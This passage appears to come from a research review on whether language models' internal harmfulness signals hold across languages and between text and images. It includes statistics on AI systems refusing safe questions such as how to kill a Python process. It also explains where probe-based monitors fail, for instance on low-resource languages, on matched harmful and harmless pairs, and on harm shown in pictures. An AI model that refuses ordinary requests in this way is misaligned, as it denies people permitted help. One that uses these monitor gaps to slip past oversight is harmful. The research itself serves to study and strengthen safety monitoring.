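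The researchers then computed a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages and measured how far each prompt's activity lay along it. These scores separated harmful from harmless prompts well, even in the low-resource languages. Most languages had an AUROC above 0.85, and the weakest were far above chance.

A model can separate the prompts this well and still fail to refuse the harmful ones, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmful English prompts score 6, 7 and 8, harmless ones score 1, 2 and 3, and the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful Swahili prompts score 3, 4 and 4.5 and harmless ones score 0, 1 and 2, the AUROC is 1.0 in both languages, but the model refuses none of the harmful Swahili prompts.

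Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on the direction, and adding more of the direction to the model's activity restored refusal, though low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones. They also built a classifier that decided whether to add or remove the direction for each prompt. After they calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, refusal of harmful prompts in those languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose only to about 13%.

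They concluded that "the representation is intact" and that the models fail to act on it. The evidence better supports their more cautious statement that a complete absence of information about harmfulness can't explain many of the failures.

All the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so they were easy to tell from the harmful ones. The researchers also tested their classifiers on two further collections of harmful prompts, one translated by native speakers and one written or edited by Indonesian speakers. For Gemma, the best classifiers reached balanced accuracies of 0.93 and 0.90. But neither collection has matching harmless prompts, so the harmless prompts still came from Alpaca. Every test was therefore like comparing the fraud with the recipe in the grid.

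The direction's effect on refusal doesn't settle the question either, because models sometimes refuse because of a word or a subject. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused 38% of them outright and another 22% in part. A direction that controls refusal in such a model could well represent dangerous-sounding topics rather than harm.

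### What easy negatives teach a probe

A probe that learns from easy negatives may not even track the topic. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful English prompts from everyday ones in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was more than 95% accurate for most pairs of collections. Probes trained on one collection of forbidden questions detected at most 15% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

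To see what the probes had learned, the researchers used a language model to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its phrasing. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the prompts as harmless. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful collections, where many prompts ask how to do something.

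Words mattered too. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of XSTest's safe questions.

These are failures of the probes, and the models may still represent bread as harmless. If all the harmful examples have one style and all the harmless ones another, a probe can separate them by style just as well as by harm. Translations can preserve phrasing and subject along with harm, so high scores in 23 languages don't show which of these the direction tracks.

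### The reply with XSTest prompts

In September 2026, Balani and Panda made this objection to Aziz and colleagues in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They trained probes for Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B on English prompts only, then applied them unchanged to translations into nine languages. The probes used each model's activity on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

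The easy condition used harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection, and harmless ones from Alpaca. The hard condition used harmful and harmless prompts from XSTest. A classifier that used only prompt length scored an AUROC of 0.69 in the easy condition and 0.53 in the hard one, so even length partly distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in the easy condition.

XSTest has ten types of safe question, with 25 of each. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, as in killing a Python process. Others use figures of speech, concern video games, ask for definitions or ask about historical events. Röttger and colleagues made small edits to these questions to produce 200 unsafe contrasts, for example by changing killing a process to killing a person.

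Balani and Panda mistakenly call this set's 200 contrasts "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", which describes the other 250. The error doesn't affect their scores, because they still used the 200 unsafe questions as the harmful class and the 250 safe ones as the harmless class.

The table gives the AUROC in each condition. The English scores come from cross-validation, which tests a probe on prompts left out of its training.

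| Language | Resource level | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
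| Hindi | Medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, the English probe works almost perfectly in every language on Qwen, which agrees with the 23-language study. With XSTest prompts, it still works well in high- and medium-resource languages, but much less well in Telugu and Swahili. In Amharic it does little better than guessing, and the 95% confidence interval for Qwen (0.496 to 0.601) includes 0.5.

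One plausible reason is that the two conditions require different amounts of understanding. A model can recognize that a Swahili prompt is about killing from a few familiar words, but to tell whether the target is a person or a computer process, it has to work out how the words fit together. A model with a weak grasp of Swahili might do only the first, so its signal for the topic would carry over from English better than its signal for harm.

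However, the harmful prompts changed between the two conditions as well as the harmless ones, and Balani and Panda trained a separate probe for each condition. They used the layer with the best English score for each condition, which in Qwen was layer 13 of 28 for the easy one and layer 23 for the hard one. Many studies have found that languages share less in late layers, so the choice of layer may account for some of the fall, although French and Spanish lost almost nothing at the later layer. A cleaner test would keep the harmful prompts, the probe and the layer fixed and change only the harmless prompts.

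Balani and Panda also conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their test can't quite show this, because they trained no probes on those languages. Qwen may represent the harmfulness of a Swahili prompt in a direction that an English probe doesn't use. The scores do show that much less of the English signal works in Swahili when the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones, and that is the relevant measure of whether the signal is shared.

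### Whether translation or tokenization explains the fall

Bad translations could produce the same result. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small translation model, then used the same model to translate them back into English. They compared the back-translations with the originals using chrF, which measures how much the character sequences overlap and gives identical texts a score of 100.

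Amharic had the lowest chrF, at 55.5, and the largest fall in AUROC. Across the nine languages, the correlation between chrF and the fall in Qwen's AUROC was −0.75 (p = 0.020), but without Amharic it was −0.46 and no longer significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same chrF, about 68, but their AUROCs fell by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. The researchers also calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after subtracting the linear effect of a third. With the effect of chrF subtracted, resource level was still correlated with the fall in both Qwen (0.695, p = 0.038) and Aya (0.709, p = 0.032).

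This makes general translation quality an unlikely explanation, but chrF can miss the errors that matter most here. One wrong word can turn a safe XSTest question into an unsafe one and barely change the score. Many of the safe questions also depend on an English double meaning. If a translator renders "killing time" literally, the Telugu version may be about killing, and translating it back may restore the English idiom and hide the mistake. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of five Indian languages, used a different automatic translation score and warns that the score doesn't measure whether a harmful request is still harmful after translation. Native speakers checked a sample for that study, but Balani and Panda report no such check.

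A tokenizer that has seen little Telugu splits its words into many small pieces, which may make a prompt harder for the model to process. Qwen uses 8.19 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, but only 1.07 in Mandarin. The correlation between this ratio, called fertility, and the fall in AUROC was 0.59 in Qwen (p = 0.093) and 0.72 in Aya (p = 0.029).

When the researchers controlled for both chrF and fertility, the partial correlation of resource level with the fall dropped to 0.28 in Qwen (p = 0.465) and 0.42 in Aya (p = 0.261), neither of which is significant. Fertility wasn't significant either once they controlled for chrF and resource level. The researchers can't separate the two explanations because they tested only nine languages, and the low-resource ones also tend to have high fertility. In the abstract, they mention that fertility explains part of the effect, but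 the only p-value they give there is the significant one from before they included fertility.

The Hindi results are evidence that fertility does not fully explain the drop in AUROC. In Qwen, Hindi has slightly higher fertility than Amharic (5.34 against 5.16), yet its AUROC fell by only 0.069. Balani and Panda make the same argument for Aya, but it is weaker there because Hindi's fertility is about half of Amharic's.

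### Matched pairs on the same topic

Replacing a computer process with a person changes the topic as well as the harm. Schwarz (2026) tried to hold the topic constant in *The Entanglement Wall*. He paired each harmful request, written in innocent-looking language, with a harmless one that has the same topic and similar wording but asks for a different action. He has not published the pairs, but an invented example would be a request for help forging a signature on a cheque and a request for help spotting a forged one.

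In the first version of the study, from July 2026, he computed harmfulness directions from broad collections of harmful and harmless prompts in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The directions had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on new prompts from separate collections, but 0.590 to 0.690 on 163 matched pairs. Balani and Panda cite these figures as earlier evidence that easy negatives inflate a probe's score. They leave out the results on his main subset, where the directions scored 0.656 to 0.819. That subset consists of 70 pairs that an independent safety classifier had labelled as he intended.

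In these 70 pairs, the disguised requests are more harmful than their twins. The models gave harmful help in 26% to 61% of their answers to the disguised requests, compared with at most 1.4% of their answers to the twins.

A revised version covers five models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the AUROCs on its 70 main pairs range from 0.701 to 0.860. It also reports that the harmful request outscored the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. The two measures can differ because AUROC also compares requests from different pairs. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 in one pair and 5 and 4 in another, the harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but the AUROC is 0.75 because the harmless request in the first pair outscores the harmful one in the second.

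In this example, the score depends mostly on the topic, and harm raises it slightly. If the real directions work the same way, they track both topic and harm. A monitor with a single threshold would then have trouble separating harmful requests from their harmless twins. Schwarz found that thresholds that caught at least 94% of the harmful requests also flagged between 69% and 99% of the twins.

The directions responded to more than vocabulary. Classifiers that used only the frequencies of words or character sequences scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad collections but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, well below the directions' scores.

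For three of the models, Schwarz got much better results with a variant of the direction that allows for how much the model's activity normally varies in each dimension. He fitted it on about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, with no matched pairs among them, and its AUROC on the 70 pairs was between 0.945 and 0.974. The models therefore represent much of the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic, but a simple average difference misses it. Schwarz also changed the training data and the way he averaged over tokens, so it isn't clear which change helped.

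The pairs have some weaknesses. A word-frequency classifier trained on some pairs and tested on others scored 0.955, so the wording still reveals a good deal about the harm label. When Schwarz had a language model check the pairs, it agreed with 94% of his harm labels but classified the two requests as having the same framing in only 72% of pairs. All the pairs are in English.

### Why the XSTest and matched-pair results differ

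In English, a probe scored 0.997 on XSTest, and a direction scored as low as 0.590 on matched pairs. These results don't conflict, because the training data differed and so did how closely the harmful prompts resembled the harmless ones.

| Test | Prompts used to fit the probe or direction | What the harmful and harmless test prompts share | AUROC in English | AUROC in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
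| Balani and Panda, easy | AdvBench and Alpaca | Little | 1.000 | 0.912 to 1.000 |
| Balani and Panda, hard | XSTest | Words, often not topic | 0.997 to 0.998 | 0.547 to 0.995 |
| Schwarz, broad | Broad collections | Little or only words | 0.996 to 0.999 | Not tested |
| Schwarz, 163 pairs | Broad collections | Topic and much of the wording | 0.590 to 0.690 | Not tested |

Balani and Panda trained their hard-condition probe on XSTest, so it could have learned any difference between the safe and unsafe questions, including differences unrelated to harm. For example, many of the safe questions concern fictional characters, video games or nonsensical forms of discrimination. Schwarz derived his directions without using his matched pairs, so testing them on those pairs shows how well an ordinary harm direction handles new harmless requests.

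A probe that recognizes only topics can classify many XSTest questions correctly, since computing and murder are different subjects, but it can't separate the members of a matched pair, which share a topic. In Schwarz's revised study, the thresholds that flagged most of the harmless members of these pairs flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions. XSTest is therefore a good test of whether a probe depends on dangerous words but a weaker test of whether it depends on dangerous topics. It isn't easy for every detector, since a separate sensor in Schwarz's work, which monitors the model while it writes, blocked 60% to 68% of the same safe questions.

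The probe's performance fell in Swahili and Amharic even though it was trained and tested on the more lenient of the two kinds of hard negative. A direction fitted to broad collections and tested on matched pairs in Swahili would probably do even worse, though nobody seems to have tried this.

### Harm, moral judgement and the missing tests

Matched requests can also show which information a model uses when it refuses. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, by copying parts of its internal activity between the two requests in each of 42 pairs. The copied parts came from a "moral subspace", a small set of directions computed by comparing moral stories, fables and ethics examples with neutral text.

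As he copied more of this subspace, the model's judgements of right and wrong changed more, but its refusals changed no more than when he copied a single harm direction. He estimates that about three-quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the moral subspace. Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and much less on what the model uses to judge right and wrong. A similar but less conclusive test on Llama-3.1-8B suggested that its refusals depend on broader moral content.

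The moral subspace also has a problem with easy negatives, because he computed it by comparing moral texts with neutral ones. A probe told the two apart with 100% accuracy at all 25 stages of OLMo-3's training that he examined, as one might expect if it recognized only that a text was about morality. His finding that the subspace affects judgements of right and wrong is better evidence that it contains more than the topic.

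No published study appears to have run a matched-pair test of harm across languages. The closest is *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), which tests ordinary text classifiers, not a language model's internal activity, on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half of its 144 test sentences use a misogynistic slur and half condemn the use of one, with the slur hidden in all of them. The best classifier handled about 82% of the pairs correctly. It accepted every condemnation but misjudged 14 of the 72 abusive sentences as harmless. It could have done this well by spotting phrases such as "mat bolo" ("don't say it"), so even a test that contrasts use with condemnation can be partly solved from cue words.

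Matched-pair tests of harm also seem to be missing for SAE features in any language, and Schwarz lists SAEs among the methods he did not try. The best SAE precedent is the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which fired on a misspelling in a program but not on the same misspelling in English prose. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested deception features only on deceptive behavior, namely lies in their hidden-role game and a few examples of insider trading by a model. Most of the features were inactive in both. They did not test the same features on definitions of deceit, condemnations of it or harmless secrets.

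## Features shared between text and images

In 2005, neuroscientists reported single neurons in the human brain that responded to a particular celebrity, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and the written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described similar neurons in CLIP, a vision system from OpenAI.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn an input into a single vector called an embedding. Training on captioned images from the internet brings the embedding of each image close to that of its caption. One neuron in the image encoder responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the word "spider" written in an image. In an older vision network, a neuron for faces responded to photographs but hardly at all to drawings or text. These findings are about individual neurons, not SAE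 features.

The CLIP neurons also respond to things associated with their main subject. The researchers labelled about 650 images by hand for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. More than 90% of the images that activated it most strongly were related to him, but it also fired weakly for people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. A neuron for Hitler responds to his face and to Nazi symbols, and also to loosely related things such as German food. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares these neurons to "the visual version of a topic feature". It also mentions a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content, and suggests the neuron might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. The neuron would only need to represent the topic to do this.

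### Words inside the picture

CLIP's image encoder had learned to recognize written words, and a word could outweigh everything else in an image. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI described a neuron for finance that fires on both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. Photographs of handwritten words often caused misclassifications too.

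Later models still make this mistake. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading written words lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. It also cites research that traced the problem in CLIP to particular attention heads in the later layers of the image encoder.

A feature that fires on a picture may be responding to words in the picture. For example, the keylogger advertisements that activated the backdoor feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may well have had words on them. A researcher could test this by erasing the words, or by putting the same words on an unrelated picture, and seeing whether the feature still fires.

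### Sharing between separate encoders

In CLIP and similar models, images and text go through separate networks, and the model compares only the final embeddings. In a language model that takes images, the image vectors go through the same layers as the words, so a feature can be shared in a stronger sense. Results from one kind of model may therefore not hold for the other.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on image and caption embeddings from CLIP and three other models. They gave each feature a modality score, the proportion of its activity that comes from images:

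$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{image}} + \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ on images or on text. A feature scores 1 if it fires only on images, 0 if it fires only on text, and 0.5 if it fires equally on both. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and these features accounted for almost all of the activity.

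The directions of the features suggest that the models represent images and text in related ways. The researchers tested how well each direction separates image embeddings from text embeddings. Many directions did little better than chance, even though the corresponding SAE features activated for only one kind of input.

Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's threshold. Suppose a "dog" feature scores 0.5 on photographs of dogs and 0.4 on captions about dogs, and the SAE keeps only features that score above 0.45. The feature is then on for the photographs and off for the captions, so its modality score is 1 even though the two scores differ by only 0.1. On inputs without dogs, it scores about 0 for both photographs and captions, so its direction is of little use for telling them apart in general.

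They also found many pairs of features, one for images and one for text, that have similar directions and tend to be active on matching images and captions. For example, a visual feature for surfboards is linked to several text features for descriptions of surfboards. Searching only for single features that are active on both images and text would miss these links.

The two features in such a pair can still point in quite different directions. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings from four models of this kind, then looked for features that were active on matching images and captions. In CLIP, the activations of an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees.

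Lee and colleagues show mathematically why a single SAE tends to split such a concept. If the dictionary has enough room, it reconstructs the embeddings best by giving each direction its own feature. If one feature has to serve for both, the best direction is halfway between them. When $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions, this compromise loses a fraction

$$\frac{1 - \rho}{2}$$

of the concept's squared strength. For baseball, that would be 21%. Training therefore favours separate features unless the researchers add a term that rewards sharing, which makes the reconstruction worse.

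The two explanations are compatible, since a concept can have somewhat different directions in images and text and also fall on different sides of a threshold. Some of the measured angle may also be noise, because SAEs don't learn exactly the same features each time they are trained. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained an SAE five times on the same embeddings, the 512 most active features had an average similarity of 0.92 between runs, but the average over all 4,096 features was only 0.16. The unstable features were mostly for rare things such as yaks. A feature for a particular kind of fraud would probably also be rare in a collection of everyday photographs.

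The correspondence between image and text features is still useful for finding an image's caption. Lee and colleagues matched the features of their two SAEs after training, then searched for captions using the matched features. The top result was correct 16.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the best method that used one dictionary for both images and text.

### Reading image tokens with a text dictionary

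Venhoff and colleagues studied features shared between text and images inside a language model. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2B without changing Gemma, so the features they found on image vectors must be ones Gemma already had before it received any images.

At each layer, they measured the text SAE's average reconstruction error on the image vectors and the fraction of its dictionary that was active:

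$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{number of active features on } \mathbf{v}_i}{F}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is one of the $N$ image vectors at that layer and $F$ is the size of the dictionary. For comparison, they made the same measurements on text that contained the information in the picture.

They also checked whether the active features matched what was in the image. They discarded features that fired on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text used for labelling, because very common features are not very informative about a particular image. For each of 1,000 images, they then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether any of the labels of the three strongest remaining features strongly matched something in the image.

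The number of active features fell with depth and levelled off around layer 18 of 26, where the error and the label match also levelled off. It makes sense that the three measurements changed together, because a few features can reconstruct a vector well if it is close to a combination of a few directions that the SAE learned from text. Otherwise, the SAE activates many features and still reconstructs the vector badly, and the labels of those features mean little. The label check is still necessary because the error would also be low if the later layers had turned every picture into the same typical text activity.

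Venhoff and colleagues suggest that this takes 18 layers because the image encoder's output has more in common with the language model's middle and later layers than with its early ones. This explanation is plausible, since early layers mostly process individual words and pieces of words, while the image encoder's output already represents objects and scenes. The experiment doesn't test it directly.

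The user's question can't have activated these features, because the image vectors came before it and tokens in Gemma receive information only from earlier tokens. Words in the picture could have activated them, because the image encoder came from CLIP and can respond to written text. The label test is also lenient, since only one of three labels has to match.

Kravets and colleagues found this late alignment in two sizes of Gemma but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where the label match stayed low at every layer. Each model has its own SAEs, so the difference may come from the SAEs rather than the models. When the researchers added an SAE term to the projector's training, image vectors resembled text from the first layer onwards in both model families. The label match roughly tripled for Gemma-2-2B with the DINOv2 image encoder.

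Kravets and colleagues then used directions from the text SAE to change what the model reported seeing. They chose the parts of a picture that contained an object, such as a cat, and subtracted the direction for "cat" or added the one for "dog". The table gives the number of failures in 100 pictures for Gemma-2-2B.

| Image encoder and projector training | Failed removals | Failed replacements |
|---|---|---|
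| DINOv2, ordinary training | 88 | 97 |
| DINOv2, with the SAE term | 4 | 13 |
| CLIP, ordinary training | 67 | 78 |
| CLIP, with the SAE term | 78 | 89 |

The added training term made text directions work on images with DINOv2 but not with CLIP, apparently because CLIP often puts the information about an object in the wrong part of the picture. An object's feature activated most strongly on the object itself in 93% of cases with DINOv2 and 20% with CLIP.

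In one example, adding a text direction for "danger" to the vectors for an image of a dog changed the model's answer from yes to no when it was asked whether the dog was safe to approach. So a text direction for a fairly abstract idea can affect how a model describes a picture. But this is a single example, and it involves danger rather than wrongdoing. The researchers had also trained the model's projector to align images with text features, so the result shows that such sharing is possible but doesn't show that it arises in ordinary training.

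### Shared features that the model may not use

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-Next, an open model in which training on images had also changed the language model. The researchers trained SAEs on a mixture of image and text tokens at five layers. Human raters looked at 25 features from each layer and described separately what activated each one in text and in images. A feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features rose with depth, but with only 25 features per layer, a single feature changes a layer's share by four percentage points.

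The researchers also tested whether directions taken from text could change how the model described an image. They first confirmed that directions taken from images could do this. They took the difference in average activity between image tokens for two kinds of object and added it to the tokens of a new picture. When they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic but kept the outdoor setting.

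Two kinds of direction taken from text, neither of which was an SAE feature, worked no better than random directions. One was the difference between the vectors that the model uses to output the two objects' names. The other came from the model's activity when it processed those names.

Rajaram and colleagues set all the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in the early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 had almost no effect on their coherence. By then, the model has apparently copied what it needs from the image tokens to the text tokens. The image tokens come to look more like text in the later layers, when the model no longer uses them much.

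The zeroing experiment alone doesn't prove that the later image tokens are useless, because a coherent description can still be wrong. But steering with image directions also became less effective with depth, which also suggests that the later tokens are useless.

A feature can activate on both text and images without serving the same function in both. Suppose a feature for "dog" fires at layer 20 on both the word "dog" and the image tokens of a dog. On the word, later layers may use the feature to write the next part of the answer. On the image tokens, it may have no effect, because the model copied the information about the dog to the text tokens several layers earlier. A list of the inputs that activate the feature would be the same whether or not it had an effect on the image tokens.

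This raises the question of whether Gemma-2-2B's answers depend on the features found from layer 18 onwards, where the match with text features was best. Venhoff and colleagues didn't change any of these features to find out. The successful steering by Kravets and colleagues fits the explanation from LLaVA-Next, since their training made image vectors resemble text from the first layer, where the model presumably still relies on them.

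### Features that fire on both but mean different things

A feature can also fire on both text and images without having the same meaning in both. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on image and text tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images. AI models then summarized what activated each feature in images and in text, and judged whether the two summaries agreed. The last column of the table is the product of the other two percentages.

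| Layer | Features that fire on both | Of those, features with consistent meanings | Share of all summarized features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% | 29.4% | 23% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 32.7% | 25% |
| 15 | 68.1% | 32.2% | 22% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 30.8% | 20% |

About two-thirds to three-quarters of the features fire on both text and images, but at most about a quarter have consistent meanings. The share doesn't rise with depth as it did in LLaVA-Next. The models and judges differ, so it isn't clear which pattern is more typical.

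Some features respond to unrelated concepts in images and text. Liao and colleagues also trained an improved SAE that encourages neighbouring parts of an image to share features. One of its features responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Another responds to city skylines in images and to descriptions of Pomeranian dogs in text. If a researcher labelled either feature from text alone, the label would be wrong for images.

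Features were also less consistent on images than on text. Liao and colleagues used embeddings from a separate model to measure how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to one another. Features that fire on both images and text scored about 0.5 for images and 0.87 for text. These scores may not be fully comparable, because random snippets of text may already be more similar to one another in those embeddings than random pieces of images. In one picture, a feature that was supposed to detect a hat also fired on a black suit, probably because of the colour. The improved SAE raised the image score at layer 5 from 0.510 to 0.546 and the share of consistent features from 29.4% to 33.7%.

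A study can also overstate how much text and images share features if it takes both sets of features from text. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA 1.5, an earlier relative of LLaVA-Next, to define a concept such as a clock, then showed it a picture of one and asked for a description that didn't name it. The same features tended to be active in both cases. But the researchers took the features for the picture from the model's written description, not from the image tokens. Two texts about clocks would probably share features even if the model represented the picture itself quite differently. Olson and colleagues call the result qualitative and preliminary.

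### Faces drawn in text

A language model can also be given pictures as text, without an image encoder. ASCII art makes pictures out of ordinary characters, and SVG code describes a drawing as a list of shapes, such as a yellow circle with two small black circles inside it. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, Anthropic, October 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fires on prose about eyes in several languages and on the eyes of ASCII and SVG faces. The researchers found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using SAEs trained on a middle layer.

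All these inputs are text, so the results don't show whether the features respond to photographs. But they do avoid the problem of words inside pictures, because the researchers removed every comment and description that could have identified the drawing. The character "@" and the code for a circle share no words with a sentence about eyes.

Whether the feature activates depends on context. An "@" on its own doesn't activate it, but an "@" does after a few characters that outline the top of a head. In SVG, a small circle activates it only if a larger circle for the face comes first. When the researchers moved the eyes before the face in the code, the feature stopped firing, even though the rest of the face was still there. Order matters because the model reads from beginning to end, so it processes the eyes without any information about the face that follows. Similarly, in a dog drawn by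 a person, a nose feature fired only when the researchers moved the nose from before the eyes in the code to after them.

Context can also mislead the model. In the code for another drawing of a dog, the researchers moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes. The mouth feature then fired most strongly on the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle. They don't know whether the collar's shape and colour or its position near the eyes caused this.

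Some of the features also affect what the model draws. Tarng and colleagues gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. Lowering a feature that normally precedes the word "smile" made the model draw a frown, and lowering it less produced a straight mouth. The same feature turned an ASCII smile into a frown, and raising a feature for "cat" added ears and whiskers. In these experiments, features that lead the model to output a concept worked better than features that respond to the concept in its input.

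Tarng and colleagues present their work as preliminary. They mainly tested concrete things such as faces and animals, and they leave open whether any features respond to more abstract ideas across these formats.

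## Harm shown in images

Most studies of harm in images measure how often a vision-language model refuses requests about a picture, and few examine SAE features. A low refusal rate is hard to interpret because describing a violent picture is often legitimate. A model that describes a photograph of a stabbing may have failed to recognize the stabbing, or may have recognized it but had no reason to refuse a journalist or content moderator.

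Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, measured recognition and judgement separately, using 1,567 images they collected of 75 unsafe concepts in nine categories, including deception. To test recognition, they had eight models choose the concept in each image from four options. To test judgement, they asked whether an image was safe in a general setting, such as on social media. LLaVA-7B, a small open model, scored 0.93 on recognition but 0.37 on judgement. The multiple-choice format makes recognition easier because the right concept is among the options, but the gap is still very large.

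In *VLSU*, a 2026 benchmark for images combined with text, changing the instructions lowered Gemini-1.5's refusal rate on unsafe content from 90.8% to 53.9%.

### The same pictures with three kinds of question

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) separated the harm in the picture from the harm in the question. The study tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, using 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the models refused when given as plain text.

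The researchers paired each picture with the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a fixed "procedural" question that described the image as showing an activity and asked for detailed steps to perform it. The eight image conditions included no image, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and an image of the harmful request as text. This made about 11,300 prompts per model, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

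When the question itself was harmful, the picture usually had little effect on whether the models refused, and five of them refused more than 90% of the time in every condition. The table gives the percentage of refusals for the other two kinds of question.

| Model | Unrelated question, no image | Unrelated question, ordinary photo | Unrelated question, harmful picture | Procedural question, harmful picture | Procedural question, harmful text as image |
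|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.5 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 8.8 | 24.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 2.7 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 2.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
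| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

When a harmful picture was paired with an unrelated harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Answering such a question does no harm, so the ideal refusal rate is close to zero. Li and colleagues nevertheless take the low rates as a sign that the models' safety mechanism responds mostly to the text and little to the image. In several models, ordinary photographs led to about as many refusals as harmful pictures did, so many of the refusals may come from the mismatch between the question and the picture.

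The procedural question is a better test because the harm comes only from the picture. Li and colleagues call the question neutral, but next to a picture of someone making a bomb, it amounts to a request for bomb-making instructions. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across models. Four models refused about nine times out of ten, so they probably recognized something harmful in most of the pictures. The study doesn't report how often they refused the same question about ordinary photographs, which we would need to know to be sure.

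A low refusal rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because a model may recognize harm in an image and still answer. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the time, but the version that reasons before answering refused only 50.8%. Reasoning seems unlikely to have made the model worse at seeing what was in the pictures.

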